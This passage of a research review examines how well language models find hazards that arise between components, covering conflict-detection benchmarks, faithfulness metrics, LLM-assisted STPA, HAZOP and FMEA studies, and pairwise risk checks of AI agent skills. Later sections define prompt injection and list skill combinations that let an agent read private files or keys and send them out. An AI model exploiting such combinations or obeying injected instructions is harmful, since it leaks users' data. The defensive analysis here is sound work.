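A reader of a plant's files has to find the two sentences that matter among thousands. In *Overlap, Unique and Conflict*, Hossain and Karmaker (2026) studied this search separately from the inference that follows it. They collected about 22,000 pairs of texts on the same subject, such as two news reports of one disaster or two reviews of one scientific paper, and tested 14 open models on finding the statements that conflict.

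Five of the models took three versions of the test. In the first, the model received two clauses and had to say whether they conflicted. In the second, it received the relevant clauses from both texts and had to match them up. In the third, it received only the two complete texts and had to extract every conflicting pair. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 100.

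| Model | Judge a given pair | Match given clauses | Search two full texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 75.1 | 46.5 | 18.5 |
| Phi-4-14B | 86.5 | 79.4 | 30.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 87.3 | 74.9 | 48.6 |

The strongest model could usually recognise a conflict, but its score fell by almost half when it had to find the conflict itself. The columns are not perfectly comparable, because a model can get many yes-or-no questions right by guessing, and the search version required nearly exact wording. In 22.7% of 300 sampled errors by Gemma-4-31B across all the extraction tasks, the model had found relevant content but copied the wrong stretch of text or changed its wording.

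Models produced the answer key, and people checked samples of it. The checkers agreed least on conflicts. The researchers turned off the models' built-in reasoning because in a pilot it produced very long outputs without better results. They tested no model larger than 35 billion parameters. Further training on the task raised Qwen-3-8B's score for conflicts to 50.8, above that of a model about four times its size, so the weakness comes at least partly from too little training on the task.

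*Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (2026) cites psychological research in which human readers also struggled to notice contradictions in unfamiliar texts, especially when the contradictory statements were far apart.

Conflicts are in one respect easier to search for than interaction hazards, because conflicting statements are about the same thing, while the two halves of a hazard may have little in common. Hossain and Karmaker looked for each sentence's counterpart by measuring its similarity to the sentences in the other text. For conflicts, the most similar sentence was the right one 37% of the time, and the right one was among the five most similar 80% of the time. A search by similarity could well match the pump's limit with the controller's delay, since both passages mention the pump and its inlet valve, but it would be much less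 likely to match a leg deployment test with a rule about how software reads a sensor.

*ImpliRet* (2025) tested search programs on questions whose answers were only implicit in the right document, so recognising it required arithmetic or general knowledge. The best program averaged 14.9 on a scale where 100 means that the right documents always come first. A model given only the right document answered the questions easily.

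One practical answer is to let a search program propose candidates and a language model judge them. *ABCD-LINK* (Basch, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2025) used this method to link sentences in peer reviews to the sentences they discuss, and to link sentences in news articles that report the same fact. The search program proposed 10 or 20 candidates for each sentence, and the model worked best when it considered them all at once. People approved 73% of the links the system suggested, more than twice the rate for good search programs alone. This approval rate measures precision and does not count the links the system missed.

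Combining evidence from different documents is sometimes easier for a model than combining evidence from different pages of one document. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) includes 372 questions that require evidence from more than one page, half within one document and half across documents. Accuracy was 61.2% within documents and 75.7% across them. The paper suggests that questions about two documents often ask for an explicit comparison, such as which of two events happened first, so it is clear what to look for. Within a single document, accuracy was 72.4% when the relevant pages resembled each other and 34.8% when they did not. Across documents, resemblance made little difference. Unlike a model answering a comparison question, someone looking for an unknown hazard does not know in advance which items to compare.

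Even when given a question, the best models miss details in professional documents. *GDP.pdf* (2026) tested frontier models on 100 questions about professional PDF files, such as construction drawings and insurance documents with amendments. By July 2026, no model had passed a third of them, and three models had passed only 2%. Models did better when they could look up the answer in one table or figure, but a footnote or a link to another page usually made them fail. Each question concerned a single file, and the models had no extra tools. Some failures came from misreading floor plans and plots rather than failing to combine facts.

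Two other recent benchmarks have useful designs for the hazard problem. *AGORA* (2026) uses fixed collections of workplace files and asks questions that a model cannot answer from prior knowledge alone. *XL-DocBench* (2026) has questions that span up to 2,303 pages, including 218 questions whose answers are not in the documents. A model that answers one of these 218 questions instead of abstaining makes the same mistake as one that declares the power supplies of two pumps to be separate when the file doesn't mention them.

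### Asking for a summary or asking a question

Most of these tests ask the model something specific. Hossain and Karmaker note that in earlier tests on long texts, too, a question or some other stated need guides the model. Their own task gives no hint about where the conflicts are, but it still tells the model to look for them. A person who asks for an overview of a plant's documents usually doesn't ask a specific question or tell the model to look for conflicts.

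DeYoung and colleagues saw this difference while writing instructions for GPT-4. When they asked it to summarize the film reviews, it summarized each one and gave no overall verdict. Telling it to use the same language as the reviews changed little. Giving it an example helped, as did asking for an "opinionated summary", and in the end they also told it to use its own words. They looked at only five films while developing the instructions and reported no scores for the ones they discarded. Still, they directly observed a model that recombined the reviews when told to "summarize" and gave an aggregate judgement only when asked for one.

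Experiments on related tasks show how much the instruction matters. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), two vision-language models reviewed scientific manuscripts that contained 145 verified errors. They found 12.1% of the errors with an ordinary review prompt and 22.2% with a prompt that told them to verify the manuscript. Both models are fairly old, and each error lay within a single manuscript rather than across several.

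*DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025) studied models that answer questions from search results that may disagree. All the models handled disagreements much better when they were told what kind the results contained, and asking them to reason about possible disagreements also improved their answers. Without this help, the best model identified the type of disagreement correctly 65.3% of the time.

Telling a model to think in steps has less consistent effects. In Hossain and Karmaker's tests, it raised the conflict score of one 32-billion-parameter model from 16.1 to 35.5 but lowered that of Gemma-4-31B from 48.6 to 46.1. In HiddenBench, GPT-4.1 agents scored 23.3% on the three original tasks with ordinary discussion, 36.7% when told that others might have different information, and 46.7% when told to share everything. The most effective instruction was more specific. In a two-round exchange before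 voting, each agent had to state one or two relevant facts and give one reason why the leading option might be wrong. This raised GPT-4.1's score on the set of 18 tasks from 3.7% to 80%.

*InsightEval* (2025), a benchmark for programs that look for findings in data, separates finding insights from summarizing them. It uses one prompt to get a quantitative and non-trivial insight from the model, and a later prompt to get a concise summary of the insights already found. A tool for system overviews could likewise prompt the model to work out what one document implies about the limits stated in another before writing the overview.

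Some hazards are hard to find whatever the instruction, because the evidence is something missing rather than something visible on the page. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) asked models to check chains of reasoning into which the researchers had inserted errors, with five attempts at each item. The models caught contradictions in every attempt and caught invented facts in 95.6% of attempts, but they caught omissions in only 28.4%. They missed more than half of the omissions in all five attempts. The missing line in Mars Polar Lander's code was an omission of this kind.

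No published experiment appears to have tested the question directly. Such an experiment would give two groups of models the same component documents, asking one group only for a summary and the other to look for dangers that arise between components. Some sets of documents would need to contain hazards that follow from two or more documents, and others only harmless facts, so that researchers could measure both recall and precision. The results on manuscripts, conflicts and divided facts all suggest that the second group would find more hazards, but they don't show how many more, or how many false alarms it would raise.

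### Faithfulness against inference

People who use summaries also want the opposite quality, which researchers call *faithfulness*: a summary should contain nothing the sources don't support. Content that a model makes up is called *hallucination*. Engineers waste time on hazards that a summary invents, and someone may be killed if they rely on a safeguard that doesn't exist.

Automatic tests of faithfulness can penalize a valid inference. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) describes SummaC, a metric that uses a program trained to judge whether one text implies another. It checks each statement in a summary against the source, and unsupported statements may count as hallucinations. The pump fire follows from the manual and the specification taken together, so an ideal checker would accept it. But if the checker compares a statement with only one passage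 at a time, it will find that neither passage implies the fire and reject the warning, even though that is the most valuable sentence in the summary.

Language models now often judge faithfulness. *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris, 2025) found that their judgements commonly agreed best with human judgements. A capable model could recognise that the fire follows from the two documents together if it received both passages. If it had to find them first, it would face the same search on which Gemma-4-31B scored 48.6.

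Training a summarizing model to score well on such tests rewards it for staying close to the wording of its sources. The checker never penalizes a sentence copied from the manual, but it penalizes a correct inference whenever it fails to recognize that the sources support it. How much inference a model loses this way is unknown, because none of these works compares models before and after such training. An instruction to use only information from the documents could have a similar effect, even without training.

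The chlorine hazard in the food factory is harder to classify. *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (2025) defines a hallucination as a fact that a model generates solely from its own knowledge rather than the source document. The warning about the drain comes partly from the two cleaning procedures and partly from chemistry that neither one describes. It isn't a hallucination under this definition, because the procedures mention the bleach, the acid and the drain. A checker that tests whether the documents state that chlorine will form would still mark the warning as unsupported.

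A faithfulness check should reject some warnings, such as a flat statement that the pumps at plants North and South share a power supply, because their file does not establish this. But a strict checker could also reject a warning that begins "If the pumps share a supply", because the file never mentions that possibility. The software could instead list its inferences separately from its summary, with the source sentences and outside knowledge behind each one. An engineer could then check the inference about the pump fire by comparing 30 seconds with 60, and would know that someone still had to inspect the switchboard to check the warning about the supply.

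## How well do language models carry out hazard analysis?

Language models can draft much of a hazard analysis. In the published experiments, reviewers accepted between under half and nearly all of a model's entries. The experiments provide little evidence about interaction hazards, because most gave the model only the system's name or a single description of the whole system, and their figures do not distinguish hazards that arise between parts from those that begin with a broken part.

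An experiment is most relevant to system overviews if the model had to work from component documents and listed interaction hazards that experts had missed. No published result described here meets all these conditions.

### ChatGPT with and without experts

In *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023, journal version 2025), Qi, Zhao and colleagues used ChatGPT to apply STPA to two systems. One brakes a car automatically when a collision is near, and the other manages electricity demand by adjusting how much power customers draw so that the grid does not overload. The researchers used published expert STPAs of each system as their standard, and two independent teams of experts checked the results. The comparison covered only one command per system, for which the published analyses list four unsafe control actions for the brakes and six for the grid.

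The researchers tried three ways of dividing the work. In the simplest, they named the system and the method and asked for the whole analysis at once. For the brakes, ChatGPT produced two of the four published entries. It missed braking when there is no risk of a collision and braking for too long or too short a time, both of which a system could command with no part broken. Its list of unsafe control actions included a sensor that fails to detect an obstacle and brakes that fail to activate, which are the kind of component failures an FMEA would start from.

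In the second arrangement, the researchers asked ChatGPT for one STPA step at a time and accepted its answers without correction. In the third, experts corrected each answer before asking the next question. Both arrangements covered every published entry and added others, and the third did best. The researchers concluded that ChatGPT, with careful design, "may outperform human experts".

However, the corrected lists were partly the experts' own work. When the researchers asked for a control structure of the grid system, ChatGPT gave a generic one with a controller, sensors and feedback. The experts replaced it with a detailed account of the messages each module sends and which modules receive them. Their edited list of unsafe control actions also includes an entry about capacity limits that is not in ChatGPT's answer and matches the published analysis word for word. So at least some of the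 agreement with the earlier experts probably came from the experts who edited the lists, who had access to the earlier analysis.

The other main conclusion is that ChatGPT is inadequate without human intervention. This is based on the entries it missed and on its inconsistency, since asking the same question again could produce a different list.

One entry was clearly an interaction hazard. When questioned step by step about the grid, ChatGPT listed conflicting commands, such as a local controller trying to increase the load while the central controller tries to reduce it. The grid could become unstable even if each controller did its job. Qi and colleagues listed this among the entries that the experts should have considered. But ChatGPT had no document showing that two controllers in this system could act on the same load, so the entry is a conditional hazard drawn from general knowledge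 of power grids. The researchers did not check whether the conflict could occur, and they did not count interaction hazards separately.

They also tested whether ChatGPT found more unsafe control actions when it had more detail about the system. They asked it separately about each of 54 commands, taken from control structures at three levels of detail. The average number of correct unsafe control actions per command differed by less than one between levels, and none of the differences was statistically significant. If ChatGPT had been using the surrounding parts to find hazards, more detail should have helped. But the simplest level had only five commands, too few to rule out a difference of two or more correct unsafe control actions per command.

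Instructions made more difference. The researchers asked about each of 38 grid commands three times, once with a plain question, once with a prompt that followed general advice on prompting, and once with a prompt that spelled out the elements of an unsafe control action.

| Comparison | Correct entries per command | Share of entries that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| General recipe against plain question | +1.26 (not significant) | +3.3 points (not significant) |
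| STPA prompt against plain question | −0.24 (not significant) | +9.2 points |
| STPA prompt against general recipe | −1.50 | +6.0 points |

The general recipe produced a longer list than the STPA prompt, but with more wrong entries. An engineer looking for unexpected interactions might still prefer the longer list if someone has time to check it.

### Models working alone

Kaya, Bovell, Sujan and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, had ChatGPT and Google's Gemini carry out whole analyses without help, using STPA and the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM). In FRAM, an analyst lists the functions a system performs, such as checking a patient's identity or drawing up a drug, then asks how each function varies in everyday work and how that variation affects the others. The method is almost entirely about interactions, including ones in which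 nobody has made a serious mistake.

Kaya and colleagues concluded that neither ChatGPT nor Gemini used systems thinking or followed up on its answers to earlier prompts. ChatGPT generally gave fuller answers and kept more closely to the prescribed format. The conclusion about systems thinking is a judgement of how the models reasoned, not a count of interaction hazards or a test of whether experts had missed any. It is still the most direct evidence that a model can produce an analysis in the format of a systems method without relating the parts to one another. The failure to follow up is serious because every step of STPA builds on the previous one. Qi and colleagues had also observed that an error in an early step led to larger errors later.

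Sujan, Slater and Crumpton (2025), in *How can large language models assist with a FRAM analysis?*, had tried earlier versions of these models on examples from healthcare and aviation, but kept the analyst in the conversation. Their findings were exploratory, though they saw an opportunity for analysts who use the models as assistants.

Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, had proposed a similar division of labour, which they called co-hazard analysis. The analyst asks the model whether a particular condition could contribute to a particular hazard, or how the failure of one part might contribute to it, and then judges the answers. The first kind of question already pairs a condition with a hazard, as in Swanson's closed discovery, so an engineer with a folder of component documents would still have to think of the pair.

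### One diagram and fifty answers

*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that less than half of the model's output was correct in an early study by Diemert and Weber. In a 2024 study by Charalampidou and colleagues, which asked ChatGPT about one command at a time, about half was correct. Raeisdanaei and colleagues thought a model would do better if it had information about the whole system.

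In one test, GPT-4o was given a picture of the control structure for an aircraft's wheel brakes, taken from Leveson and Thomas's handbook. The prompt also contained eight losses, eight hazards and some example entries. The model was asked for 50 unsafe control actions and then for 50 loss scenarios, which explain how a hazard could arise. People familiar with STPA sorted the answers.

| Output | Correct and useful | Correct but useless | Incorrect |
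|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe control actions | 39 | 6 | 5 |
| Loss scenarios | 49 | 1 | 0 |

The unsafe control actions were sensible STPA entries, such as braking during the take-off roll or releasing the brakes too early during landing. But the improvement over earlier studies could have several causes, because the researchers changed the model, prompt, system and judges at once. GPT-4o may also have seen the handbook during training.

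The score for loss scenarios is questionable. Some of the eight hazards in the prompt came from the handbook's other examples, including a satellite, a drone and a nuclear power plant. GPT-4o linked 22 of its 50 scenarios to hazards from these other examples. In one, a communication error stops a satellite from collecting scientific data. The reviewers rated all 22 correct and useful, although the analysis was of an aircraft's wheel brakes. The researchers defend the rating because STPA allows a scenario to lead straight to a hazard without an unsafe command, but the scenario still has to be about the system under analysis. Without these 22, the number of useful scenarios falls from 49 to 27.

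The paper prints the first five scenarios, and all of them start with trouble in one part:

- an autopilot malfunction
- a structural failure in a wing
- an error in the taxiing system
- a failed ground-proximity system
- the satellite's communication error

None of the five describes two working parts that cause a hazard when they interact. Five out of 50 is a small sample, and the researchers did not count how many of the rest were interaction hazards. They found that the output was largely different from the examples in their prompt, but they did not compare it with a complete expert analysis, so nobody knows whether it contained anything experts would have missed.

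A smaller test in the same paper comes closer to joint inference. GPT-4o received 75 pairs, each with a hazard and a loss from one of five systems in the handbook, and had to decide whether the two were linked. It found every link recorded in the handbook. Its precision ranged from 50% for a radiation therapy machine to 100% for two of the systems.

The researchers examined the false alarms and found that several were links the handbook should have had. One hazard was that someone other than the patient is unnecessarily exposed to radiation, and one loss was physical injury to "a patient or nonpatient" during treatment. The handbook does not connect them, but GPT-4o did. The link is hardly surprising once the two statements are read together, yet experts had left it out. The test put the two statements side by side, whereas someone reading a plant's files would first have to find them among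 thousands of others.

### A thousand hazards for two dollars

Raeisdanaei and colleagues decided in advance to ask for 50 entries, whereas Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, let the list grow. They used GPT-4o to support an STPA of a simple web application that recommends hiking trails. From a description of the application, they and the model listed 20 groups of people it might affect, then 145 losses for those groups and 1,159 hazards that could lead to the losses. Analyzing all the losses took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars.

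They then used the model to merge similar hazards into 50, while a person supervised how broad each should be. Each entry covers about 23 originals. One entry is that the application recommends trails "in ecologically sensitive areas or during hazardous conditions", which combines damage to nature with danger to hikers. The merged list is easier to read, but like any summary made in stages, it may have lost some of the conditions under which a hazard arises.

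Few of the steps for finding interactions applied to the existing application, because it had almost no safeguards to analyse. The researchers designed some safeguards and examined one command in detail, the data scientists' decision to change the language model inside the application. GPT-4o suggested that the data scientists might rely on the improvements in a new version without checking how it would interact with the outside services the application calls. This is an interaction hazard because the new version and the services could each work as specified.

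Hong and colleagues wrote that the process turned up many hazards they would not otherwise have anticipated. They did not compare the list with an independent expert analysis, count the interaction hazards or report how many of the 1,159 were wrong. The model's input was again a single description of the application.

### HAZOP, FMEA and the car industry

A HAZOP depends on specialists who know different parts of the design, such as the control engineer and the pump engineer in the overheating pump example. A single model can replace them only if it has the facts each would bring.

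In *AI-assisted HAZOP*, a paper for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium, Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025) tried to automate the early stages of a HAZOP for a portable unit that produces drinking water. They split the task into several prompts, included worked examples and told the model to reason in steps. People who knew the system then reviewed the results for coverage, accuracy and usefulness. A model might do well on all three by listing many single-component failures, such as blocked filters and failed pumps, without finding any interaction hazards.

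*Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2026) recommends better prompts, further training on the subject and stronger reasoning to make such analyses more reliable. In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models*, Seldon (2025) compared hazard analyses and other safety documents that models had drafted from real system descriptions with those of experienced engineers. Seldon assessed relevance, completeness and compliance with safety principles, and concluded that models could assist engineers but not replace them. Measuring completeness against an engineer's document does not show whether a model found something the engineer had missed.

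In FMEA, a model has to fill in a table of the ways parts can fail. Lynch, Lorenzi and colleagues (2024), in *FMEA Builder*, built a tool for this at IBM and found that models could correctly generate over half of the key content. Reliability professionals they polled viewed the idea favourably. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025), a review of the field, reports that models estimated severity, probability and ease of detection inconsistently, and that people had to check the results. An analyst multiplies these three scores, so small inconsistencies compound. On a five-point scale, raising each score from 4 to 5 nearly doubles the risk number, from 64 to 125.

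*From Documents to Database* (2025) comes closest to using component documents. It presents an interactive program that engineers can use to create a new FMEA from reference documents about industrial equipment. This requires some of the same reading as writing a system overview, since a failure and its effects may be described in different places. But each row of an FMEA starts from one failure, so a tool that filled in every row correctly could still miss a hazard like the early engine shutdown on Mars Polar Lander.

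Hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), a method carmakers use, has a similar bias towards failures because the standard behind it, ISO 26262, covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics. *Accelerating the Design Phase* (Nouri, 2024), a thesis from Chalmers University of Technology, describes an accident outside that scope. Another vehicle struck a pedestrian, who landed in the path of a robotaxi. The robotaxi hit the pedestrian and slowed down, then moved forward and dragged them because it had wrongly located them at its side. Investigators found no hardware or software failure. A second standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards from designs that are inadequate even when they work as intended.

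Nouri developed and evaluated a prototype that uses a language model for HARA. The thesis also adapts STPA for projects in which several organizations develop parts of the same car, where documents are most likely to stay separate. Nouri presents the two approaches as alternatives and does not combine them. Using a language model for an STPA that spans several organizations' documents would be a good test of whether summaries can reveal interaction hazards.

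Industrial benchmarks for HARA are also beginning to appear, such as *SAFARI* (2026), which concerns analyses made with the help of language models. If such a benchmark scores agreement with engineers' lists, a model gets no credit for finding a hazard the engineers missed.

### Slots that a program creates

In most of these experiments the model decides what to consider, and it can leave something out without anyone noticing. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) gave part of that decision to an ordinary program. The user supplies a short description of one system and a list of commands its controllers might give. A language model writes the losses, the hazards and the control structure. The program then creates a slot for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe control action. The model must fill each slot with a specific unsafe control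 action or explain why none applies.

For the plant with the pump that can catch fire, the command "close the inlet valve" would get four slots, including one for cases in which closing the valve causes a hazard. The model could record the fire hazard there if the description included the pump's 30-second limit and the controller's 60-second delay. The program cannot supply either figure, but it ensures that the model has to consider whether closing the valve causes a hazard.

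The program also gives each unsafe control action a slot for a safety constraint. Automatic checks then look for faults such as vague wording, missing confidence ratings and references to standards that may not exist. If a check finds an error, the tool withholds the PDF and e-mail versions until someone corrects the analysis or records a reason for overriding the check.

The tool was run on three systems (a car's emergency brakes, a medical infusion pump and a drone that lands itself) with one model from each of five vendors. All the models received the same instructions and ran at the least random setting. The table shows averages per system. The third column is the second divided by four, and the last is how many of the 21 expected themes a keyword search found in the analysis.

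| Model | Unsafe control actions | Implied number of commands | Safety constraints | Themes (of 21) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45.3 | 11 | 35.3 | 5.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 62.7 | 16 | 59.0 | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90.7 | 23 | 80.3 | 9.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 101.3 | 25 | 98.0 | 10.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 182.7 | 46 | 177.3 | 11.7 |

The division by four is an inference from the published counts. Each model's total across the three systems is a multiple of four, and every model wrote fewer constraints than unsafe control actions. The counts therefore appear to include entries where the model explained why nothing applied. If so, nearly all of the fourfold spread comes from the control structure, since Claude Sonnet 4 put about 46 commands in its diagrams of the three systems and GPT-4o put about 11. The program makes each model address all four types, but only for the commands in that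 model's own diagram.

A longer list may be more thorough, or it may split one command into several and include some that hardly matter. Nobody can tell which from these numbers, because no safety engineers have independently scored the analyses. Tetteh and colleagues call such scoring the most important validation still missing.

Each model usually gave similar totals when the researchers repeated the analysis. They ran four of the models (all except GPT-4o) two more times with different random seeds, the numbers that set a program's random choices. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and system, the standard deviation was at most 12% of the average. But totals differed widely between models. For the car's brakes, Gemini listed exactly 112 unsafe control actions every time and Claude averaged 152 with a standard deviation of 4, while Llama averaged only 53. An engineer who ran one model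 three times and got similar totals might think the list was complete, even though another model could have listed three times as many unsafe control actions.

The wording of the description also changed the result. In another experiment, the researchers ran the tool on a description of itself, using GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They wrote three versions of 66, 227 and 490 words, all with the same components. The analyses contained 60, 48 and 80 unsafe control actions respectively, so the longest version produced two-thirds more than the medium one. The shortest version left out the part of the tool that compares several models' answers, and its analysis missed the hazard that this part might miscount similar findings. Summarizing a system before analyzing it could lose hazards in the same way.

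Any estimate of how many hazards two models share depends heavily on how the entries in their lists are matched. The tool first matched entries by their identifiers, so it reported total disagreement when two models gave the same controller different names. A later version compares the words in each entry, but its match rate was 43 to 61 percentage points lower than that of a program that compares meanings.

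### Does the slot method find interactions?

The tool's "constitution", a set of 21 principles for the model's analysis and eight for running the tool, tells the model to consider hazards between components, particularly in their interfaces, communication channels and shared resources. The program does not let the model skip any of the four types, but the model can ignore the instruction about interactions because the program creates no slots for them and none of its automatic checks tests whether the model looked for any. Interaction hazards are one of the themes in the keyword search, but the researchers report only the total number of themes. Even a separate figure would show only that certain words appeared, not that the hazard was real.

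The 21 principles for the analysis changed what models wrote in response to 20 requests that the researchers designed to provoke unsafe behaviour, such as inventing a standard, leaving out types of unsafe control action or sounding too certain. The average safety score, on a scale from 0 to 2, rose from 1.03 without the principles to 1.85 with them. The experiment measured whether the model followed good practice and reported honestly, not how many real hazards it found.

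Another experiment tested whether a model can identify hazards that its input does not mention. The researchers described a tool that reviews software changes, listing its controllers and commands. They left out record-keeping, changes of model version and *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions for a language model inside text that the model processes. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 together covered all eight safety themes that the researchers expected for an AI tool. One constraint the models wrote was to treat every change from an outside author as untrusted data. Prompt injection is an interaction hazard because the reviewing model and the text it reads may each be working normally.

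However, the eight themes are the constitution's eight principles for the tool itself, so the prompt already contained them and told the models to list an unsafe control action for most of them. With that help, the models applied general questions to a system whose description did not raise them. But given the same full set of principles, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini included none of the eight themes in their analyses of the car brakes, infusion pump and drone.

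The choice of model also mattered. When the tool analysed its own description, the two Claude models together covered all eight themes, while the GPT-4o pair covered only three with the same instructions. Without any principles, the GPT-4o pair covered an average of 4.7 themes over three runs. So the principles did not help the weaker models, at least as measured by a keyword search. Most of the other experiments with published figures used GPT-4o or earlier versions of ChatGPT, so their scores may understate what stronger models can do.

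A program could also create slots for interactions. ChatGPT's example of two grid controllers that give opposing commands would need a slot that names both commands. A system with 46 commands has 184 ordinary slots and 1,035 pairs of commands. If each command in a pair could be unsafe in any of four ways, there would be 16,560 combined slots, 90 times the number of ordinary ones. Tetteh and colleagues spent only tens of dollars on model calls for all their experiments, so filling these slots would probably be affordable. But engineers would have to read the answers, and most would probably only explain why nothing applies.

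## How many real risks turn up when software parts are checked in pairs?

Comparing every pair of parts in a large collection takes a program little computation, provided someone has told it what to look for. Researchers have done this for *skills*, add-ons that give AI agents new abilities. (An agent is a language model that uses software tools, for example to open files or run programs.) Each skill comes with its own document, whose author can't know which other skills a user will install.

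In a check of 1,520 skills, a rule flagged about 22% of the pairs in which both skills had passed on their own. A human reviewer examined a sample of the flagged cases and judged roughly one in five to be a real risk. This suggests about 4% of these pairs were risky.

### Secure parts that leak when connected

Some military computers hold both secret and public data. A security property called *non-interference* guarantees that nothing the secret users do can change what the public users see. McCullough (1988) showed in *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* that systems can each have this property even when the system formed by connecting them does not.

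*Multilevel Security*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook on security engineering, describes a small device that fails in this way. It combines two secret input streams of bits, *H*<sub>1</sub> and *H*<sub>2</sub>, with a random key, *R*. The combining operation, written ⊕, gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match, so applying the same key twice cancels it out. The device sends *H*<sub>1</sub> ⊕ *H*<sub>2</sub> ⊕ *R* to a public output, where it looks random to anyone without the key, and sends a copy of the key to a secret output. The device is provably secure on its own.

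Suppose a technician then runs a cable from the secret output back to the second input. *H*<sub>2</sub> now equals *R*, so the public output is *H*<sub>1</sub> ⊕ *R* ⊕ *R* = *H*<sub>1</sub>, which reveals the secret data. The device's specification is still accurate. A reader could warn from it that feeding the key back in would expose the data, but would need a wiring diagram to see whether anyone had done so.

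In the chapter's second example, American evaluators once allowed a certain grade of computer to hold data from Unclassified up to Secret, or from Confidential up to Top Secret, but never Unclassified and Top Secret together. If an engineer connects one computer of each kind at the Secret level, the pair holds data from Unclassified up to Top Secret, although each computer obeys the rule.

A security property can survive when components are connected. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995), in *The composability of non-interference*, proved McCullough's conjecture that non-interference survives if the connections contain no feedback, and gave a method for preserving it when there is feedback. McCullough (1990), in *A hookup theorem for multilevel security*, described a different property, restrictiveness, which connected systems keep if each of them has it. So checking components one at a time can be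 enough if the checkers choose the right property. According to *Multilevel Security*, however, feedback is everywhere in real systems, and designers often build components to different policies or inconsistent requirements.

### A theorem about what agents can do

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves a similar result for AI agents. In this framework, a *capability* is anything an agent or tool can do, and a rule states which capabilities together make another one available. The *closure* of a set of capabilities is everything available after applying the rules until they add nothing new. In one example, a travel assistant starts with two capabilities, interpreting a request and looking up the customer's profile. After five rounds of applying the rules, it has all twelve, including a discounted package that requires flight booking, hotel booking and insurance together.

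A set is safe if its closure contains nothing on a list of forbidden capabilities. The proof needs only three capabilities. Let *r* be reading private files, *s* sending data out, and *f* leaking private files, which is forbidden. The only rule is that *r* and *s* together give *f*. The closures are then:

- cl({*r*}) = {*r*}, which is safe
- cl({*s*}) = {*s*}, which is safe
- cl({*r*, *s*}) = {*r*, *s*, *f*}, which is unsafe

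Two safe sets have combined into an unsafe one, which requires a rule with at least two conditions. If every rule had only one, anything the combined set could reach would already be reachable from one of the two sets.

Spera acknowledges that logicians and security researchers have long known equivalent mathematical results, and presents the consequence for agents as the paper's contribution. Developers who check each component separately have no formal guarantee that the combined system is safe.

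The framework also gives a test for groups of agents, which are unsafe exactly when their pooled capabilities include a smallest unsafe set, meaning one that becomes safe if any capability is removed. This test works because capabilities only accumulate, so every subset of a safe set is safe and every unsafe set contains at least one smallest unsafe set. Finding these sets can take a very long time in a large system, but engineers need to do it only once for a given set of rules.

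Real plants don't always behave like this. A safe cooling system may become dangerous if an operator removes its backup pump. The model can't represent a hazard caused by something missing, such as the line of code that would have cleared the touchdown marker on Mars Polar Lander.

Spera examined 900 recorded runs from two benchmarks for tool-using agents and found at least one dependency with several conditions in 42.6% of them. An automatic procedure identified many of these dependencies, and they did not have to be dangerous to count. The results show that agents often need several capabilities at once, which is a precondition for the failure. Spera's theorem can't show how often the failure occurs, and it applies only after someone has written down the rules and the forbidden list.

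### Checking 211,575 pairs

In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) set out to count interaction failures in a real collection of skills. They tried to download all 5,128 skills listed on ClawHub, a public registry, and obtained 1,520. Most of the download failures they logged were faults in their own tool, but they logged only some of the failures, so the sample may not be representative.

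A skill is usually a document that describes its purpose and use, often with some code. An agent with several skills can use all of them in the same session. Suppose a user installs a research assistant skill that can read files and another skill that can send requests over the internet. Neither skill can leak a file alone, but an agent with both could read a private file and send it to a stranger.

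The researchers reduced each skill to eight yes-or-no entries:

- reading files
- writing files
- sending data out over a network
- accepting incoming connections
- reading environment settings, which often hold passwords and keys
- starting other programs
- using credentials
- collecting system information

A program searched the document and the code for fixed text patterns and recorded a capability if it found a match in either. The researchers also listed ten forbidden combinations, taken from security guidelines, earlier studies of malicious skills and research on Android apps.

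Of the 1,520 skills, 869 matched a forbidden combination on their own. The other 651 passed, and they form 211,575 pairs. The program pooled the entries of each pair and found at least one forbidden combination in 47,075 pairs (22.25%).

This is a form of staged summarizing, but the researchers already knew which facts mattered, so eight entries were enough to detect any combination on the list.

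The entries were often wrong. The text patterns also matched phrases such as "no API keys needed", which describe something a skill doesn't do. Wang and colleagues compared the entries for a sample of 50 skills with those of a language model. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the average was 0.17. Agreement was 0.50 for sending data out and 0.03 for reading files.

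### What the reviewer upheld

Wang and colleagues therefore treated 22.25% as an upper limit and checked a sample of the matches. A pair can match several forbidden combinations, and each match counts as one *hit*, so the 47,075 flagged pairs produced 78,878 hits. The researchers drew 20 hits for each combination, 200 in all. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 first judged each hit from the two skills' documents and the matched text. A human auditor then saw both judgements and made the final decision. A hit counted as real if both capabilities were genuine and the risk was plausible.

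| Forbidden combination | Hits | Judged real (of 20) | Implied real hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read files, send data out | 33,708 | 2 | 3,371 |
| Read environment settings, send data out | 17,808 | 5 | 4,452 |
| Use credentials, send data out | 13,568 | 5 | 3,392 |
| Use credentials, read files, send data out | 6,996 | 5 | 1,749 |
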